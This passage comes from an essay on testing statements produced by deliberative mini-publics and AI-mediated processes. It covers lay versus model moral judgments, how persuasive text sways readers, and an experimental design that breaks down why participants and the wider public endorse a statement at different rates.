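Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, found that how AI models compare with people depends on how a case is presented. In the first experiment, 590 people compared answers from six AI models with the best answers from non-experts on 12 short cases from earlier research. They judged the answers on five questions, such as which better identified the morally important features and which drew clearer conclusions. No model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any question. For a second experiment, the researchers wrote new cases that mixed the important facts with irrelevant details. Several models did significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered in these cases.

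Surveys about refined judgments usually resemble the first experiment, because respondents read a few sentences containing only the facts that somebody else chose to include. If experts contribute mainly by noticing considerations that others overlook, respondents who never see the full, untidy case cannot tell whether the experts found everything important.

People may also approve of a judgment because a text has just persuaded them. In *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment* (2023), ChatGPT sometimes argued for sacrificing one life to save five and sometimes against it. The researchers recruited 1,851 Americans and analysed the answers of the 767 who correctly recalled the advice and its source. The advice influenced their judgments. If readers can be persuaded of either side, their agreement with one is weak evidence that it is right. Organisers can check for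 this by giving a second group an equally well-written case for the opposite judgment. If 60% of each group agrees with the text it read, that agreement doesn't show that either judgment is right.

Lay approval therefore does little to confirm a moral judgment, and lay rejection does not refute one. Kilov and colleagues draw a comparison with arithmetic, where a system that predicted people's answers perfectly would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. But the comparison overstates ethicists' authority, because they often cannot prove their answers, as mathematicians can, to anyone who follows the steps. Rejection deserves more weight when people have read the reasons and can say what is missing from them. If patients object that some of them would rather not know their diagnosis, the panel needs to answer that objection, whether 5% or 60%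 of the public raised it.

### The four possible results

Participants and fresh respondents can each endorse or reject a statement. The table lists what organisers could honestly say in each of the four cases.

| | Fresh respondents endorse it | Fresh respondents reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants endorse it** | "People who worked on this accept it, and so does the public." | "People who worked on this accept it, but the public currently does not." |
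| **Participants reject it** | "The public likes this, but people who studied it do not." | "Neither group accepts this." |

When both groups endorse a statement, the organisers can present it as the public's position. But they cannot say that deliberation produced the agreement unless they know what participants thought at the start, because the two groups may have agreed all along.

The dispute between Fishkin and Lafont matters most when only the participants endorse a statement, as with electoral reform in Ontario. The organisers may then call the statement the participants' considered judgment, but not the public's present view. To claim that the public would endorse it after deliberating, they need evidence that the participants and the public differ because of what the participants learned. Exchanging statements between groups, as suggested earlier for the Habermas Machine, could provide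 that evidence. If people who deliberated in other groups also endorse the statement, Fishkin's explanation gains support.

The reverse case, in which fresh respondents endorse a statement that participants reject, gets less attention because rejected drafts rarely reach a survey. Meta's forum suggests that it can happen, since a survey of the Brazilian control group alone would have made the secret use of past conversations look acceptable. Organisers could add two or three rejected drafts to their survey. If fresh respondents like these as much as the approved statement, their endorsement of that statement does not reflect whatever participants learned.

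If both groups reject a statement, it is neither group's position, although it may still be good advice. It may also be a compromise that few people agree with but many could accept. Before discarding it, the organisers should therefore ask both groups whether they could accept it.

### Giving fresh respondents the reasons first

A middle course is to let new respondents read the participants' reasons before they answer, as Konya and colleagues did before the final vote on their AI policies. Organisers who do this can no longer blame a poor result on the public not knowing the arguments. It also answers part of Lafont's objection, since a respondent who accepts a statement after weighing the reasons is relying on her own judgment.

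Much then depends on who chooses the reasons respondents read. Participants who supported the statement may unintentionally present the other side weakly, so those who voted against it should write the case against it. Respondents still cannot ask what a proposal would cost or hear from someone it would harm. Some will also skim the page, which organisers can detect with a few factual questions.

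Organisers can fill these gaps one at a time, by adding answers from experts, then a chance to ask questions, then a discussion with other respondents. Each addition gives respondents a better basis for their answer but makes them less like the public they are supposed to represent. With all three, the organisers are running a second mini-public. The boundary between a test and a mini-public is already unclear. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) describes Konya and colleagues' final stage as one in which the public can "deliberate and vote", although its main purpose was to measure support.

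A second mini-public is still useful, because it tests whether other people reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. But it answers Fishkin's question about what people would think, and no longer shows how the public would react to the statement now. An experiment can answer both questions by randomly assigning people to one of three groups. The first reads only the statement, the second also reads the reasons for and against it, and the third spends a weekend deliberating on the issue before it sees the statement. If A_R and A_D are the shares endorsing the statement in the second and third groups, the gap between participants and fresh respondents divides into three parts:

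A_P − A_F = (A_P − A_D) + (A_D − A_R) + (A_R − A_F).

Suppose 80% of participants endorse the statement. Among people who took no part in writing it, 45% endorse it after reading only the text, 58% after reading the reasons as well, and 64% after a weekend of deliberation. Reading the reasons accounts for 13 points of the 35-point gap, and the rest of the weekend adds 6. The remaining 16 points appear only among the people who produced the statement. Learning does not easily explain those points, unless the original participants learned much more than people can in a weekend. They more likely come from the text's fit to its authors or from one of the other causes discussed earlier.

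The organisers should ask everyone to commit to the weekend before they assign the groups. Otherwise, only the keenest people will turn up for the third group, and its result will partly reflect who they are. Some people assigned to it will still drop out, so the organisers should survey them too. But people who agree to give up a weekend are not typical of the public, so a separate sample of the public should also read the statement alone, to show how much support it has now.
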